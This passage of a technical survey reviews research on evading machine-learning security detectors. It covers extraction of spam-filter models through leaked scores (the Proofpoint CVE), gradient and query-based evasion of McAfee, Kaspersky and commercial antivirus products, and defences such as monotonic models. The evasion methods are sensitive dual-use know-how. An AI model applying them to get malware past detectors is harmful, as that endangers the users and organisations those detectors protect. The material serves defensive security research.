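A filter with d features has d weights and a starting value b, or d + 1 unknowns in total. Each scored query gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough if the attacker chooses messages so that no equation follows from the others. For example, if the fourth test message had contained a link and capitals, its score of 290 would have followed from the first three, and the weight for quoting would still be unknown.

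A verdict has two possible values, so it provides at most one bit of information, and less if one value is more likely than the other. If 95% of messages pass, the average is about 0.3 bits. A whole number from 1 to 999 can provide almost 10 bits.

### The method on real models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), three years before the DerbyCon talk. They targeted models that companies rent out over the internet. Customers submit data and receive a prediction with a confidence score. Like Chrome's phishing filter, most of these models were logistic. An attacker can convert a logistic score p back into a weighted sum with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)) and then solve the same equations.

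For logistic models with two classes, the researchers needed an average of 41 scored queries, and at most 113, to build a copy that agreed with the original on every tested input. Hiding the scores slowed the attack but did not stop it. With only class labels, the method Lowd and Meek had developed for spam filters took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 times as many. A faster method, which concentrated on inputs the copy classified with low confidence, needed 827 queries to reach over 99% agreement.

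Pearce and Landers did not know which features their target used, whereas Tramèr and colleagues mostly did. A sender can also submit only a whole email, not a list of features. Tramèr and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem with Amazon's service, which sorted numbers into ranges before passing them to the model. They found the boundaries by changing a number until the score jumped, and still copied the models exactly. They did not test feature extractors for text, though they expected these to be easy to work out too. That seems optimistic for a commercial filter, which may also use information about the sender or about other people's mail.

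### Noise, non-linearity and retraining

The result for exact linear models weakens when scores are imprecise. If each score in the example could be off by up to 10 points, a weight calculated from two scores could be off by up to 20. The attacker would still see that links count against a message, but might misjudge a feature worth only 15 points. Repeating a test 100 times and averaging the scores would cut random error to about a tenth, unless the filter always gave the same message the same error.

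Rounding has a similar effect. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimal places made no difference to their attack on models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using only hard labels. A scale from 1 to 999 is roughly as precise as three decimal places, so Proofpoint's scores were coarse enough to hinder an attacker somewhat, but not coarse enough to be safe.

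Most modern detectors are also nonlinear, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. Suppose the filter in the example ignores links in messages that quote earlier ones. A message with both a link and a quote would then score 800, while the attacker's equation predicts 550. Finding all such effects takes one more query per pair of features. With 1,000 features, the attacker would need almost 500,000 queries in addition to the original 1,001.

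Tramèr and colleagues measured how much harder such models are to copy. Copying small neural networks took an average of 5,410 scored queries to reach more than 99.9% agreement with the original, and 54,100 to reach agreement on every tested input. When the networks returned only labels, an average of 108,200 queries gave about 99% agreement. They also copied a decision tree for recognising spam, using the scores to identify which branch each message had reached. After 21,808 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.7% of the test messages. They suspected that models combining many trees, like PDFrate's, would be harder to copy accurately, but did not test any.

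Retraining causes a different problem, because equations collected before and after an update describe different models. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) advises attackers not to aim for a perfect copy, partly because companies adjust their models as often as every day. Proofpoint says it updates its spam rules every five minutes, so a slow attack would span many versions. But the company does not say how much a typical update changes the score that Pearce and Landers copied. If most updates add only a rule or two against the latest spam campaign, a copy could stay useful much longer than five minutes.

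An attacker can succeed with a fairly inaccurate copy of a model. Tramèr and colleagues note that evading a model seems easier than copying it. They cite experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which substitute models agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs, yet inputs designed to fool the substitutes usually fooled the target too. Those experiments used neural networks outside email security, so the figure may not apply to spam filters.

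### An entry in the vulnerability list

On 30 March 2020, the leak received the number CVE-2019-20634 in MITRE's public list of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, anyone who collects scores from the headers can build "a copy-cat Machine Learning Classification model" and use it to write emails that "receive preferable scores". The entry is more cautious than the ATLAS case study because it describes delivering malicious emails as the attacker's goal, not as something the researchers had achieved.

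The entry covers the product "through 2019-09-08". That date more likely comes from the publication of the research than from a fix by Proofpoint. Proofpoint states in its advisory that all versions are affected, and Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding* dates the code repository to the early hours of 9 September, Greenwich time.

MITRE's entry rates the vulnerability 3.7 out of 10, or low severity, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula based on how an attack works and what damage it does. The entry lists the attack as possible over a network without an account or any action by the victim, but difficult to carry out. It lists the damage as a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability.

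The rating therefore covers the leaked information but not any harmful emails that the leak might help to deliver. If the assessors had also counted a small loss of integrity, the formula would have given 4.8, a medium severity. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), also lists a rating of 4.3, or medium, under the older version 2. Proofpoint uses the same 3.7 and adds a score of 3.5, adjusted for the existence of working attack code and a temporary fix.

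A low rating seems fair for what the researchers demonstrated, but it does not measure how useful the leak would be to a determined spammer. CVSS cannot account for how small leaks from thousands of messages can together allow an attacker to copy the model.

### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint argued that the attack works only if Proofpoint does not update its spam rules, the customer's systems return messages sent to invalid addresses, and the customer relies on MLX alone to detect spam. It said the vast majority of customers also use a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service. According to Proofpoint, this engine is immune to the technique because it updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient.

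Separate scoring should make copying harder, because test messages to one address reveal less about how the filter will treat another. But the advisory contains no test of this, and the models for different recipients are presumably similar, since most people regard the same messages as spam. Even with frequent updates, an attacker can collect new scores as long as the header is there.

The recommended fix, which leaves the model unchanged, is for customers to turn on a feature that checks whether a recipient exists before passing a message on. This stops the returned messages and the scores in them. Customers can also stop adding the header. Proofpoint says that doing so does not make the filter less effective.

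### When an informative output is a vulnerability

A typical CVE entry describes a programming mistake that the vendor can correct in a new version. Proofpoint's filter, however, presumably calculated the scores as intended and wrote them where its designers wanted them. The list's categories fit such a case poorly. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) assigns it to "Incorrect Comparison", a category for programs that compare two things wrongly, although no one had reported that error in Proofpoint's filter.

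Treating the leak as a vulnerability helped customers, who received a number they could track, an official severity rating and instructions for closing the leak. Ashkenazy and Zini had regarded their Cylance finding as a bypass, not a vulnerability, and it was less obvious what customers could do about it except wait for an update.

An output that helps attackers copy a model is best counted as a vulnerability only if the person who receives it doesn't need it. Counting every such output would be too broad, because every detector has to return some kind of result, and attackers can learn from verdicts alone, though more slowly. The returned header was a flaw by the narrower test, because someone who writes to a nonexistent address needs to know that the address is wrong but has no use for the filter's scores.

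Administrators need the scores to tell whether the filter blocked a missing message by a wide or narrow margin. This helps them judge whether a change in the settings would let too much spam through. Proofpoint says customers mainly use the header to see the rating in other services that handle a message after the filter. If those services act on the score, removing it could weaken them, even if the filter itself is unaffected.

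MITRE ATLAS's suggested measures against copying include showing fewer results, giving less precise numbers and limiting the number of queries. Each could make an administrator's work harder if the vendor applied it everywhere. It would be better to keep exact scores in a log that only administrators can open, and to remove them from messages before the messages reach a mailbox or leave the company. Services inside the company that rely on the header could still read it before it is removed.

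This separation is easier for an email filter than for an endpoint product, where the attacker can install a copy and become its administrator. But an attacker could subscribe to an email filter, or break into a company that uses one, and read the exact scores. How much these would reveal about another company's filter depends on how much the two installations share.

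## Knowing the features but not the model, 2019–2021

Skylight Cyber could reverse-engineer Cylance's model because Cylance had shipped it to every customer. A vendor can avoid this by keeping the model on its own servers. But the feature extractor usually has to stay on the customer's computer, so an attacker can still find out exactly which features the model uses. Researchers at two antivirus companies, McAfee and Kaspersky, attacked their own models to see how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

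### McAfee's detector

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tested a neural network that McAfee had trained on millions of files. The network classified programs by their behaviour, using a log of the Windows functions each program called. A feature extractor counted the calls to each of 491 functions and scaled every count to a value between 0 and 1.

The researchers compared an attacker who had the network with two who had to train a substitute model. One of these two knew the exact features, including the scaling. The other knew only which functions the detector looked at, so their substitute used only whether a program called each function, not how often. All three could add function calls but not remove any, because the malware might need them. They used the gradient of their model to choose which calls to add, and applied the changes to 28,874 malicious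 files from VirusTotal.

| What the attacker knew | Features changed per file | Malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 12 | 9.9% |
| The exact features | 2 | 14.7% |
| The function names only | Not given | 69.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the substitute was less effective than the real model because the attacker knew less. But the first two rows are not a fair comparison, since the attacker with the real model changed six times as many features. If anything, these rows suggest that knowing the exact features helped the attacker nearly as much as having the whole model.

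The drop from 69.5% to 14.7% is the more important result. A likely reason is that the yes-or-no substitute exaggerated the effect of adding a single call. Suppose the extractor gives a function the value 1 if a program calls it 20 times or more (an invented figure). Adding one call then raises the real feature from 0 to 0.05, but the yes-or-no feature jumps from 0 to 1. The attacker stops when the substitute's verdict changes, even though the real detector's output has barely changed. A yes-or-no substitute also can't represent extra calls to a function that the malware already uses.

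The exact percentages warrant some caution. The substitute's 57,170 training files seem to have been sampled from those McAfee had used for the real network, and an outsider would not have them. In a separate test, the detector missed about 12% of unaltered malware, so some files counted as evasions would probably have passed anyway. Neither point explains the large gap between the two substitutes.

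Random additions did not lower McAfee's detection rate at all, but they did help attackers evade Android malware detectors in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). The attacker added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. Random pieces got an average of 62% of the detected malware past ordinary detectors. Even a blind attacker has some success because such code works like Lowd and Meek's good words. The average rose to 83% when the attacker knew the features and skipped any piece that would not change them, and to 96% with full knowledge of the model. In this test, knowing the features gave more than half of the improvement that full knowledge gave.

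### A test on a working program

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on one malicious program for which they had the source code. They used the substitute model to choose a function, and a security researcher added calls to that function and tested the program on the real detector. The detector's confidence that the program was malicious fell from 98.43% to 88.88% after one added call, and to 0% after eight.

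This result comes from only one program, but it confirms that the attack works on real software and not just on lists of numbers. It also fits the explanation for the weaker substitute, because a model with yes-or-no features can't distinguish one added call from eight. The attacker needs the source code or some other way to insert calls, but someone who writes their own malware already has the source code.

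### Kaspersky's attack with full knowledge

In 2021, Kaspersky ran a larger experiment on the neural network it had built to resemble the one in its product. The researchers had trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and they kept the strict threshold of one false alarm per 100,000 benign files. Unlike McAfee's detector, this network examined the file itself rather than its behaviour.

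An attacker with full knowledge removed about 89% of the detections. Out of 100 malicious files, the network caught about 60 before the attack and about 7 afterwards.

The attack repeated one small calculation many times. For features such as sizes and byte counts, each step was

x ← R(x − η∇F(x))

where x is the file's list of features and F(x) is its score. The gradient ∇F(x) gives the slope of the score for each feature. The attacker moves every feature a little in the direction that lowers the score, and η sets the size of the move. R then corrects any value that no real file could have, for example by rounding a fractional number of bytes.

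Strings needed a different step, because each bit in the Bloom filter is either 0 or 1. The attacker set one bit per step, choosing the one predicted to lower the score most. In an invented example, a file scores 0.97 and the threshold is 0.90. The slope is −0.05 for setting bit 12 and −0.02 for setting bit 40, so the attacker sets bit 12. The score falls to 0.93 rather than the predicted 0.92, because the slope changes along the way. The attacker recalculates the slopes and finds that bit 40 now has a slope of −0.04. Setting it lowers the score to 0.89, and the file passes.

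### Why additions leave the program intact

Kaspersky's attacker could only add sections and strings. A program's existing code doesn't refer to a section added later, so the program usually runs as before, though one that checks its own file for changes could be an exception. Removing content is much riskier, because a string may be the name of a function the malware needs or the address of a server it contacts.

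These limits determined which features the attacker could change and in which direction. Bits in the Bloom filter could go from 0 to 1 but not back. Sizes had to stay within a reasonable range, and the byte counts for a new section had to add up to its size.

Even so, the researchers did not make every change in an actual file. Adding a real string sets several bits at once, but they set only the bit they wanted, without looking for a string that would set it. They write that this simplification had almost no effect, and it is probably a minor problem for strings, which an attacker can add freely. Still, the 89% is less certain than a result with working malware would be, because the attack on PDFrate's ten most important features had looked powerful when tested on feature values but failed on real files.

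Kaspersky also tested the two main groups of features separately. Changing only the strings removed 80% of the detections, and changing only the statistics of added sections removed up to 73%, with the best result at seven sections. Either attack alone must therefore have worked on at least 53% of the detected files. For those files, it would not have been enough to remove the strings from the model's input, a measure similar to BlackBerry's removal of the features that were easiest to tamper with.

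### No universal section

The Cylance researchers had used the same game strings for almost every file. Kaspersky's researchers looked for a section they could reuse in the same way. They averaged the statistics of all the sections the attack had created and added a section with those averages to each malicious file, but this removed only 17% of the detections. They then grouped sections with similar statistics and made an average section for each group, which removed only 25–30%.

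One problem with averaging is that if some files pass with a section of very regular data and others with a section of random data, the average of the two may help neither. Sorting the sections into groups should reduce this problem, and the result did improve. But most files still did not pass, which suggests that the right addition depends on what else is in the file.

The two products also recorded strings differently. Extra copies of the game strings had improved the results against Cylance, but a second copy has no effect on Kaspersky's Bloom filter because the string's bits are already set to 1.

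Kaspersky concluded that its network had no universal section, but the experiment does not rule out a universal list of strings, which would be closer to what worked on Cylance. The average sections appear to have included only byte statistics. The separate attack on strings set some of the same bits in many files, but Kaspersky does not report adding one fixed set of strings to every file.

When no single addition works across files, an attacker needs a model to calculate the changes for each one. Anyone could have reused the Cylance strings without understanding the product, but attacking Kaspersky's network would require the network itself or a good substitute.

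### Replacing the model in the cloud

Kaspersky next assumed that the model was on its servers and the attacker had only the feature extractor and a copy of the product. The researchers collected many files that were not in the original network's training data and turned them into features with the real extractor. They labelled the files once with the full product's verdicts and once with the original network's verdicts. They then trained several substitute networks with different numbers and sizes of layers, and used those to work out the evasions.

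The evasions transferred to the original network and worked about as well as those made with full knowledge of it, in some cases better, though the attacker needed more steps. Kaspersky presents these results as a graph without exact figures.

Kaspersky was surprised that a substitute could do better than the original, and did not explain why. One possibility is that the original network's gradient was close to zero for some files and gave the attacker no direction, as happened to Biggio and colleagues in 2013. A substitute may have a more useful gradient at the same point. An attack that takes small steps along the gradient also doesn't always find the best solution, so even using the real weights does not guarantee the best result.

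A real outsider would find this harder. Kaspersky had its own large supply of malware and could label files with the verdict of the single network it was attacking, while a customer sees only the full product's verdict. The product caught far more than the network did, so a substitute trained on the product's verdicts learns to flag many files that the network would let through. Kaspersky does not report separate results for the two kinds of labels, so it is unclear how much the difference mattered.

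### What the cloud still protects

Microsoft used a similar arrangement for its Defender antivirus in 2019. The customer's computer sent a description of a file's features to the cloud, where several models classified the file. According to Microsoft, this keeps attackers from testing malware offline, so they have to skip testing or do it where Microsoft can watch.

A good substitute model lets attackers do most of this testing offline. Kaspersky's attacker would first have to label a large collection of files by scanning them, which a vendor might notice. But Huang and colleagues seem to have trained their substitute on files that already had labels, without querying the target.

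Moving the model to the cloud therefore makes an attack slower and easier to observe, but the attacker still has the knowledge that mattered most in McAfee's test. It also lets the vendor replace the model at any time. A replacement would hinder the attacker most if it made different mistakes, but Kaspersky's substitutes worked even though their designs and training files differed from the original's.

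A vendor could also replace the hand-built features with a network that reads a file's raw bytes, leaving the attacker no list of features to recover. However, *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors and found that those with hand-built features performed better than most raw-byte networks, both under attack and on newer files.

### Distillation, noise and repeated scoring

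Kaspersky tried three ways of protecting its network, one of which was distillation. In distillation, the vendor trains a second model to reproduce the first model's scores instead of the original labels. A score of 0.7, for example, marks a file as borderline, and learning from such scores should make the second model less sensitive to small changes. Kaspersky's distilled network was still easy to fool.

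McAfee's results for distillation were worse. Huang and colleagues tested several defences against malware altered with the help of their substitute.

| Defence | Altered malware detected | Unaltered malware detected | Benign files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 88.3% | 3.6% |
| Distillation | 57.7% | 57.3% | 57.2% |
| Reducing the input to 19 combined features | 91.3% | 91.4% | 32.6% |
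| Training on altered malware | 93.1% | 88.8% | 0.5% |

The distilled model flagged about 57% of everything, so it no longer distinguished malware from harmless programs. Training on altered malware gave by far the best result, but the test files came from the same attack as the training files. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet found a reliable defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

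Kaspersky's second defence was to add noise during training. The researchers added a random number of artificial sections to each file and gave every bit in the Bloom filter a 5% chance of being set to 1. This did not help either. Random additions hadn't fooled McAfee's detector, and training a model to withstand them does not prepare it for changes an attacker chooses with a gradient.

Repeated scoring was more successful. Many neural networks use dropout during training, randomly setting some of their internal values to zero. Developers normally switch dropout off once the network is in use, but Kaspersky left it on and scored each file several times, so the scores varied. They varied more for altered malware than for unaltered malware. Flagging files whose scores varied beyond a set limit caught 50% of the altered files, but also about 10% of the unaltered ones.

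The 10% refers to unaltered malware, which the product is meant to block anyway. Kaspersky does not say how often the check would flag benign files. If that rate were also 10%, the check would wrongly flag 10,000 of every 100,000 benign files, while Kaspersky's threshold allows only one. The check would then be useful only for selecting files for closer examination.

### Monotonic models

Kaspersky also recommends monotonic models, in which adding something to a file can never lower its score. In symbols, if every feature is at least as high in x′ as in x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x). The 2021 study reports no test of such a model, but other researchers had already built some.

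Suppose a linear detector adds 3 points if a program uses a suspicious function, subtracts 2 if the program contains text from a well-known game, and flags anything that scores 2 or more. Malware that uses the function scores 3, but if the attacker adds the game text, the score falls to 1 and the malware passes. A monotonic detector cannot subtract points, so the malware still scores 3 and is flagged. However, the real game now also scores 3 if it uses the same function. The vendor must either accept this false alarm or raise the threshold and miss some malware.

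In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained and tested a monotonic model on over a million programs. They first had to remove every feature that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the randomness of a section's bytes or the network addresses a program contacts. They kept features that attackers could easily change only in the direction that doesn't help them evade detection. For example, anyone can remove a trusted publisher's digital signature from a program, but the researchers considered it difficult to obtain one for malware.

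Microsoft put its first monotonic models into Defender's cloud service in late 2018, citing this work. Contrary to the assumption about signatures, Microsoft had seen several malware groups trick certificate authorities into giving them trusted signing certificates, so its monotonic models ignore signatures. The guarantee depends on how well the vendor judges what attackers can do.

Microsoft says that its monotonic models would resist the trick with game strings, and that one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model would have caught. The monotonic models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both and combines the results. Added strings cannot lower a monotonic model's score, but they can lower an ordinary model's. The combined verdict is therefore guaranteed to resist added strings only if the ordinary models cannot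 override the monotonic one, and Microsoft does not address whether they can.

### When the guarantee fails

Kaspersky writes that monotonic models resist added sections and strings "by design". This is true only if an addition can't lower any of the features. Suppose 400 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a value typical of malware. Adding 1,000 bytes with other values leaves the count at 400 but lowers the share from 40% to 20%. If the model uses the share as a feature, its score can fall even though the model is monotonic.

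Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, demonstrated the problem with EMBER, a widely used public set of several thousand features for Windows files. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious files. An ordinary neural network still detected 82% of the files under all eight attacks, but a monotonic one detected only 71.5%. With 40 features chosen because they would be hard for attackers to lower, both networks detected every file. The choice of features therefore accounted for all of the measured improvement, although only the monotonic network came with a guarantee.

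An attacker can also try to remove suspicious content. Incer and colleagues expected this to be difficult because it might break the malware, but *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out that deletions often take the attacker little effort. Herzog and colleagues excluded removal and disguised code from their Android tests and describe removing malicious features from working malware as an open problem.

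### What monotonic models cost

Incer and colleagues' model caught 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an ordinary model. They called the difference the "cost of security", and researchers have since measured it on other kinds of data.

Kaspersky's own researchers did so in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), using logs of what programs did as they ran. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Android study used F1, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

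| Study and type of model | Measure | Ordinary | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chistyakov and colleagues, behaviour logs | AUC | 0.999998 | 0.9938 |
| Gimenez and colleagues, neural network, EMBER features | AUC | 0.916 | 0.874 |
| Gimenez and colleagues, neural network, 40 chosen features | AUC | 0.899 | 0.690 |
| Herzog and colleagues, linear model | F1 | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Herzog and colleagues, decision trees | F1 | 38.1% | 23.9% |
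| Herzog and colleagues, neural network | F1 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Herzog and colleagues, new design | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The loss in the first row is substantial, because the monotonic model ranked a benign program above a malicious one in about 0.6% of pairs, roughly 3,000 times as often as the ordinary model. But the monotonic model was far better at classifying programs while they were still running. The ordinary model's verdict changed so often during a run that its AUC fell to 0.51 if a single alarm was enough to flag a program. A monotonic model's score can only rise as the log grows, so the product can stop a program as soon as the score crosses the threshold. In one example, this would have stopped ransomware after about 350 recorded events, before it had encrypted all the files.

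MalSets, a new design by Herzog and colleagues, reduces this drawback by changing how the model combines evidence. An ordinary network adds up the contributions of all features, so many harmless ones can outweigh a few malicious ones. MalSets scores each feature separately on 200 internal scales and keeps only the highest value on each scale. It then adds up these 200 values with weights that are never negative. Adding a feature can raise the maximum on a scale but can't lower it.

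None of the five attacks in the study got any detected malware past the monotonic detectors, even with full knowledge of the model. The same full-knowledge attack almost completely evaded most of the ordinary detectors. MalSets still had an F1 score about 20% lower than the same design without the monotonicity constraint, so nobody has yet eliminated this loss in detection performance.

Whether MalSets' lower F1 is acceptable depends on how many attackers adapt to the detector. In another test by Herzog and colleagues, every malicious app was altered to evade detection, and the detectors learned from some of the altered apps each month. MalSets kept its F1 of 38.4%, while the best ordinary detector fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. If attackers alter only a small share of malware this way, the ordinary detector catches more overall, which supports Microsoft's decision to run both kinds.

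### One model and the whole product

The 89% is credible for the model Kaspersky attacked, because the company had good access to the data and no obvious reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. But Kaspersky did not try to get the altered files past its actual product, so it is unknown how many of them the product's other layers would have caught. Kaspersky presumes that other companies' models are vulnerable too, but it had no access to them.

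Additional layers help only if the altered file reaches them. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) examined a detector that saves computing time by using an early stage to select files for more intensive analysis. This filtering gave attackers more opportunities, because a file that passes the early stage may skip the later ones. A vendor that uses a fast model alone to clear files could lose much of the protection that Kaspersky expects from its other layers.

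## Attacks without inside knowledge, 2019–2026

An attacker's success against a commercial product without inside knowledge is the baseline for judging how much that knowledge adds. Four studies from 2019 to 2026 tested this on well-known antivirus products. The attackers' use of the products while preparing their files ranged from none at all to millions of verdicts.

### Files made for one detector and tried on 68 products

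In *Malware Makeover* (2021, first version 2019), Lucas, Sharif and colleagues attacked three neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, one of them a version of MalConv. They replaced instructions with equivalent ones, or moved pieces of code elsewhere in the file and filled the gaps with instructions that have no effect. They had full knowledge of the networks and used the gradient to choose among the changes.

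The researchers started from 95 malicious files and then submitted the altered versions to VirusTotal, where 68 commercial engines scanned them. This was a pure transfer attack, because the researchers knew nothing about the products' models, features or training data and had not used any of their verdicts to prepare the files.

| Version of the files | Engines that detected a typical file (median, out of 68) |
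|---|---|
| Original | 55 |
| Compressed with a common packing tool | 59 |
| Random changes | 43 |
| Changes guided by the networks | 33 to 36, depending on the variant |

More than half of the drop from 55 thus came from random changes, which require no knowledge of any detector. Such changes had almost no effect on the three networks, where at most four of 100 files got through. Some of the commercial products therefore probably failed for a different reason than the networks did. Lucas and colleagues suspect that these products rely on fragile methods such as signatures.

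One popular product, which Lucas and colleagues do not name, missed 85% of the files from one variant of the attack. Its vendor says it relies on machine learning. The figure is the most striking among many combinations of product and variant, so it is a poor guide to how the attack would perform against a product chosen in advance.

### What a VirusTotal result leaves open

In 2021, Kaspersky raised two objections to another study that had used VirusTotal, and both apply here. First, an average over all the engines does not show how the leading products did. Second, because most products still use traditional methods alongside machine learning, a missed file does not show which component the attacker fooled. For example, if a product has both a signature for a file and a model, and an altered version gets through, the signature must have stopped matching, but the model may never have flagged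 the original.

Lucas and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They found 15 vendors that advertise machine learning, and the attack reduced the median number of these that detected a file from 12 to between 7 and 9. They describe these products as especially susceptible, but the medians hardly support this, since detection fell from 80% to 47–60% for the 15 vendors and from 81% to 49–53% for all 68. They also argue that the attack must have evaded the products' models, but here they assume that the models had detected the original files.

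The comparison with random changes is better evidence. Random changes should break a signature about as often as guided ones, so the further drop from 43 engines to between 33 and 36 probably reflects weaknesses that the products share with the three networks. Machine learning would then account for seven to ten engines out of 68.

### MalGuise and five products

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), Ling, Wu and colleagues directly tested five products: McAfee, Comodo, Kaspersky, Microsoft Defender ATP and the open-source ClamAV. They avoided VirusTotal because the service advises against using it to compare products. Ling also led the 2021 survey of attacks on Windows malware detectors.

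MalGuise is a program that splits blocks of another program's code at function calls and adds instructions that have no effect. It tries different sequences of these changes and builds on the ones that work best. The simulated attacker had no access to the target's training data, features, algorithm or weights. The attacker's only assumption, which was a guess for commercial products, was that the target examined files without running them and represented each program as a graph of its code blocks and the jumps between them.

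Ling and colleagues do not report how many queries they sent to the products. Their settings allow up to six rounds of 40 attempts, or about 240 queries per file. Most successful files probably needed far fewer, because against McAfee, Comodo and ClamAV over 90% of them had only one altered block.

They started from 1,000 malicious files and also tested two simpler versions of the attack, each making only one of the two changes.

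| Product | Files that got through, both changes | Splitting blocks only | Adding instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender ATP | 70.63% | Not tested | Not tested |
| McAfee | 48.81% | 44.03% | 28.82% |
| Comodo | 36.00% | 33.41% | 30.96% |
| ClamAV | 31.94% | 29.75% | 27.22% |
| Kaspersky | 11.29% | 6.05% | 4.15% |

When the researchers used only the 25 types of added instructions that had worked most often, the rates rose by up to 4 percentage points, reaching 74.97% for Microsoft's product. All these figures are for files scanned at rest, and the researchers did not test whether the products would have stopped the malware once it ran. In a separate check of files that had evaded research models, about 92% still behaved like the originals.

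The products and the research models failed in different ways. Against two research models that classify programs by their code graphs, the full attack succeeded more than 97% of the time, while each simpler version succeeded less than 5% of the time. Against Comodo and ClamAV, the simpler versions did nearly as well as the full attack. These two products were probably relying on exact matches, which almost any change to the code would break.

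Ling and colleagues confirmed this for one file that ClamAV had detected. ClamAV's signature was a hash of the program's code section, and any change to that section produces a different hash. MalGuise made one change, and the signature no longer matched. A random change would have worked equally well, so the search had nothing to optimise in this case.

Ling and colleagues also measured how much the attack's success rate falls when a detector returns only hard labels, meaning verdicts without scores. Against the two graph-based models, it fell by no more than 1 percentage point. MalGuise needed only one or two changes to most files, so a score could do little to guide it. Proofpoint's leaked email scores had been far more useful to attackers than verdicts would have been, but those attackers wanted to copy a model.

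### Random changes against a trained attacker

*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) compared random changes to malware with an attack trained on a substitute, a research model made of decision trees. The attack used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. After training, the program could get 53.84% of malicious files past the substitute, but against leading antivirus products it succeeded only 2.31% of the time on average. Random changes of the same kinds succeeded 11.65% of the time.

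Training on the wrong target was therefore worse than no training. The program had presumably learned to use mainly the few changes that exploited the decision trees, whereas random choice produced more variety. Similarly, the evasions of Chrome's phishing filter that were most closely tailored to Google's rules were the ones that never transferred to Bitdefender. A substitute is useful only if it resembles the product in the respects the attacker wants to exploit, and a black-box attacker cannot directly check this without querying the product.

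### Locating the bytes that matter

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used queries to find which parts of a file a product reacts to. They tested ClamAV and ten commercial products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, Avast and McAfee. The researchers did not look inside the software and received only hard labels, but they could scan as many files as they liked.

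Their method, AVHunter, searches a detected file for a critical byte, meaning one whose alteration can stop the product from detecting the file. It overwrites part of the file, scans it again and uses the verdict to decide where to look next. Each scan roughly halves the region that could contain the byte, so about 20 scans are enough to find one position among a million. For files of up to 1 megabyte, AVHunter needed an average of 19.2 scans per critical byte. If the product still detected the file after that byte was changed, AVHunter searched for another.

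Each file took an average of 66.5 scans and just under two seconds. Across the 11 products, 93.26% of the malicious files had fewer than 20 critical bytes. Yang and colleagues checked the method against ClamAV's published signatures. Where they could locate the matching signature, the critical bytes overlapped with it in 97.39% of cases.

This finding suggests that most of the detections did not depend on machine learning in the way Cylance's did. Changing one byte of Mimikatz had not been enough to get it past Cylance's model. A detection that can be defeated by changing a few bytes looks more like a signature match. The remaining 7% of files may include more detections by models, but Yang and colleagues focused on files with fewer than 20 critical bytes, which they acknowledge may favour simpler detection methods. The study is therefore strong evidence about the products' file scanning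 as a whole but weak evidence about their machine learning.

### How faithful the substitutes were

Yang and colleagues next trained a substitute model for each product. Each substitute predicted both the product's verdict on a file and which regions of the file were critical. On files not used in training, the substitutes matched the products' verdicts 97.43% of the time on average. Two earlier types of substitute, trained only on verdicts for whole files, reached 94.67% and 94.50%.

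These percentages need a baseline, because two competent detectors will agree on most files even if neither has copied the other. The products classified 91.46% of the files correctly, so a model that classified every file correctly would have agreed with them 91.46% of the time. The new substitutes reduced the disagreement from that model's rate of about 8.5% to 2.6%. The clearest case is F-Prot, which classified only about 66% of the files correctly. Its substitute agreed with it 97.88% of the time, so the substitute must have reproduced most of the product's mistakes.

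The substitutes found 85% of the critical bytes on average, although the regions they marked made up only 0.05% of each file. They were least accurate for Windows Defender, where they found 75%, and only 36% of the marked regions contained a critical byte that the scans had identified.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the marked regions mattered by encrypting them and adding code that restores them when the program runs. On average, 83.78% of the altered files got past a product, with rates from 75% for ClamAV to 92% for Dr.Web. Even if the attack had failed on every file with 20 or more critical bytes, the average over all files would be about 78%. Of the 48 altered programs checked, 44 still worked.

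They also copied marked regions into harmless programs, which caused false alarms in nine of the 11 products, at an average rate of 81%. They found no region that worked for ESET or F-Prot, possibly because those products require further evidence before flagging a file.

Yang and colleagues mention transfer between products as a possible use of their method but do not report testing it. They built a separate substitute for each product. Seven months later, the substitutes for the seven products they could still test agreed with the updated versions 95.94% of the time, down from 97.53%. The success rate of the altered files had fallen by about 7 percentage points on average and by 16 for Windows Defender. The researchers had worked in isolated environments, so the vendors had probably not seen the files. A criminal who used such files on real victims could expect the vendors to respond faster.

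### From black-box to gray-box

In the scheme of Li and colleagues, Yang's attacker began with unlimited queries and no other advantage. By the end, the attacker could predict which parts of an unfamiliar file a product would react to and alter the file without scanning it first. The attacker had gained partial knowledge of the product's internals without any reverse engineering. Black-box and gray-box therefore describe what an attacker knows at the start, and with enough queries an attacker can move from black-box to gray-box.

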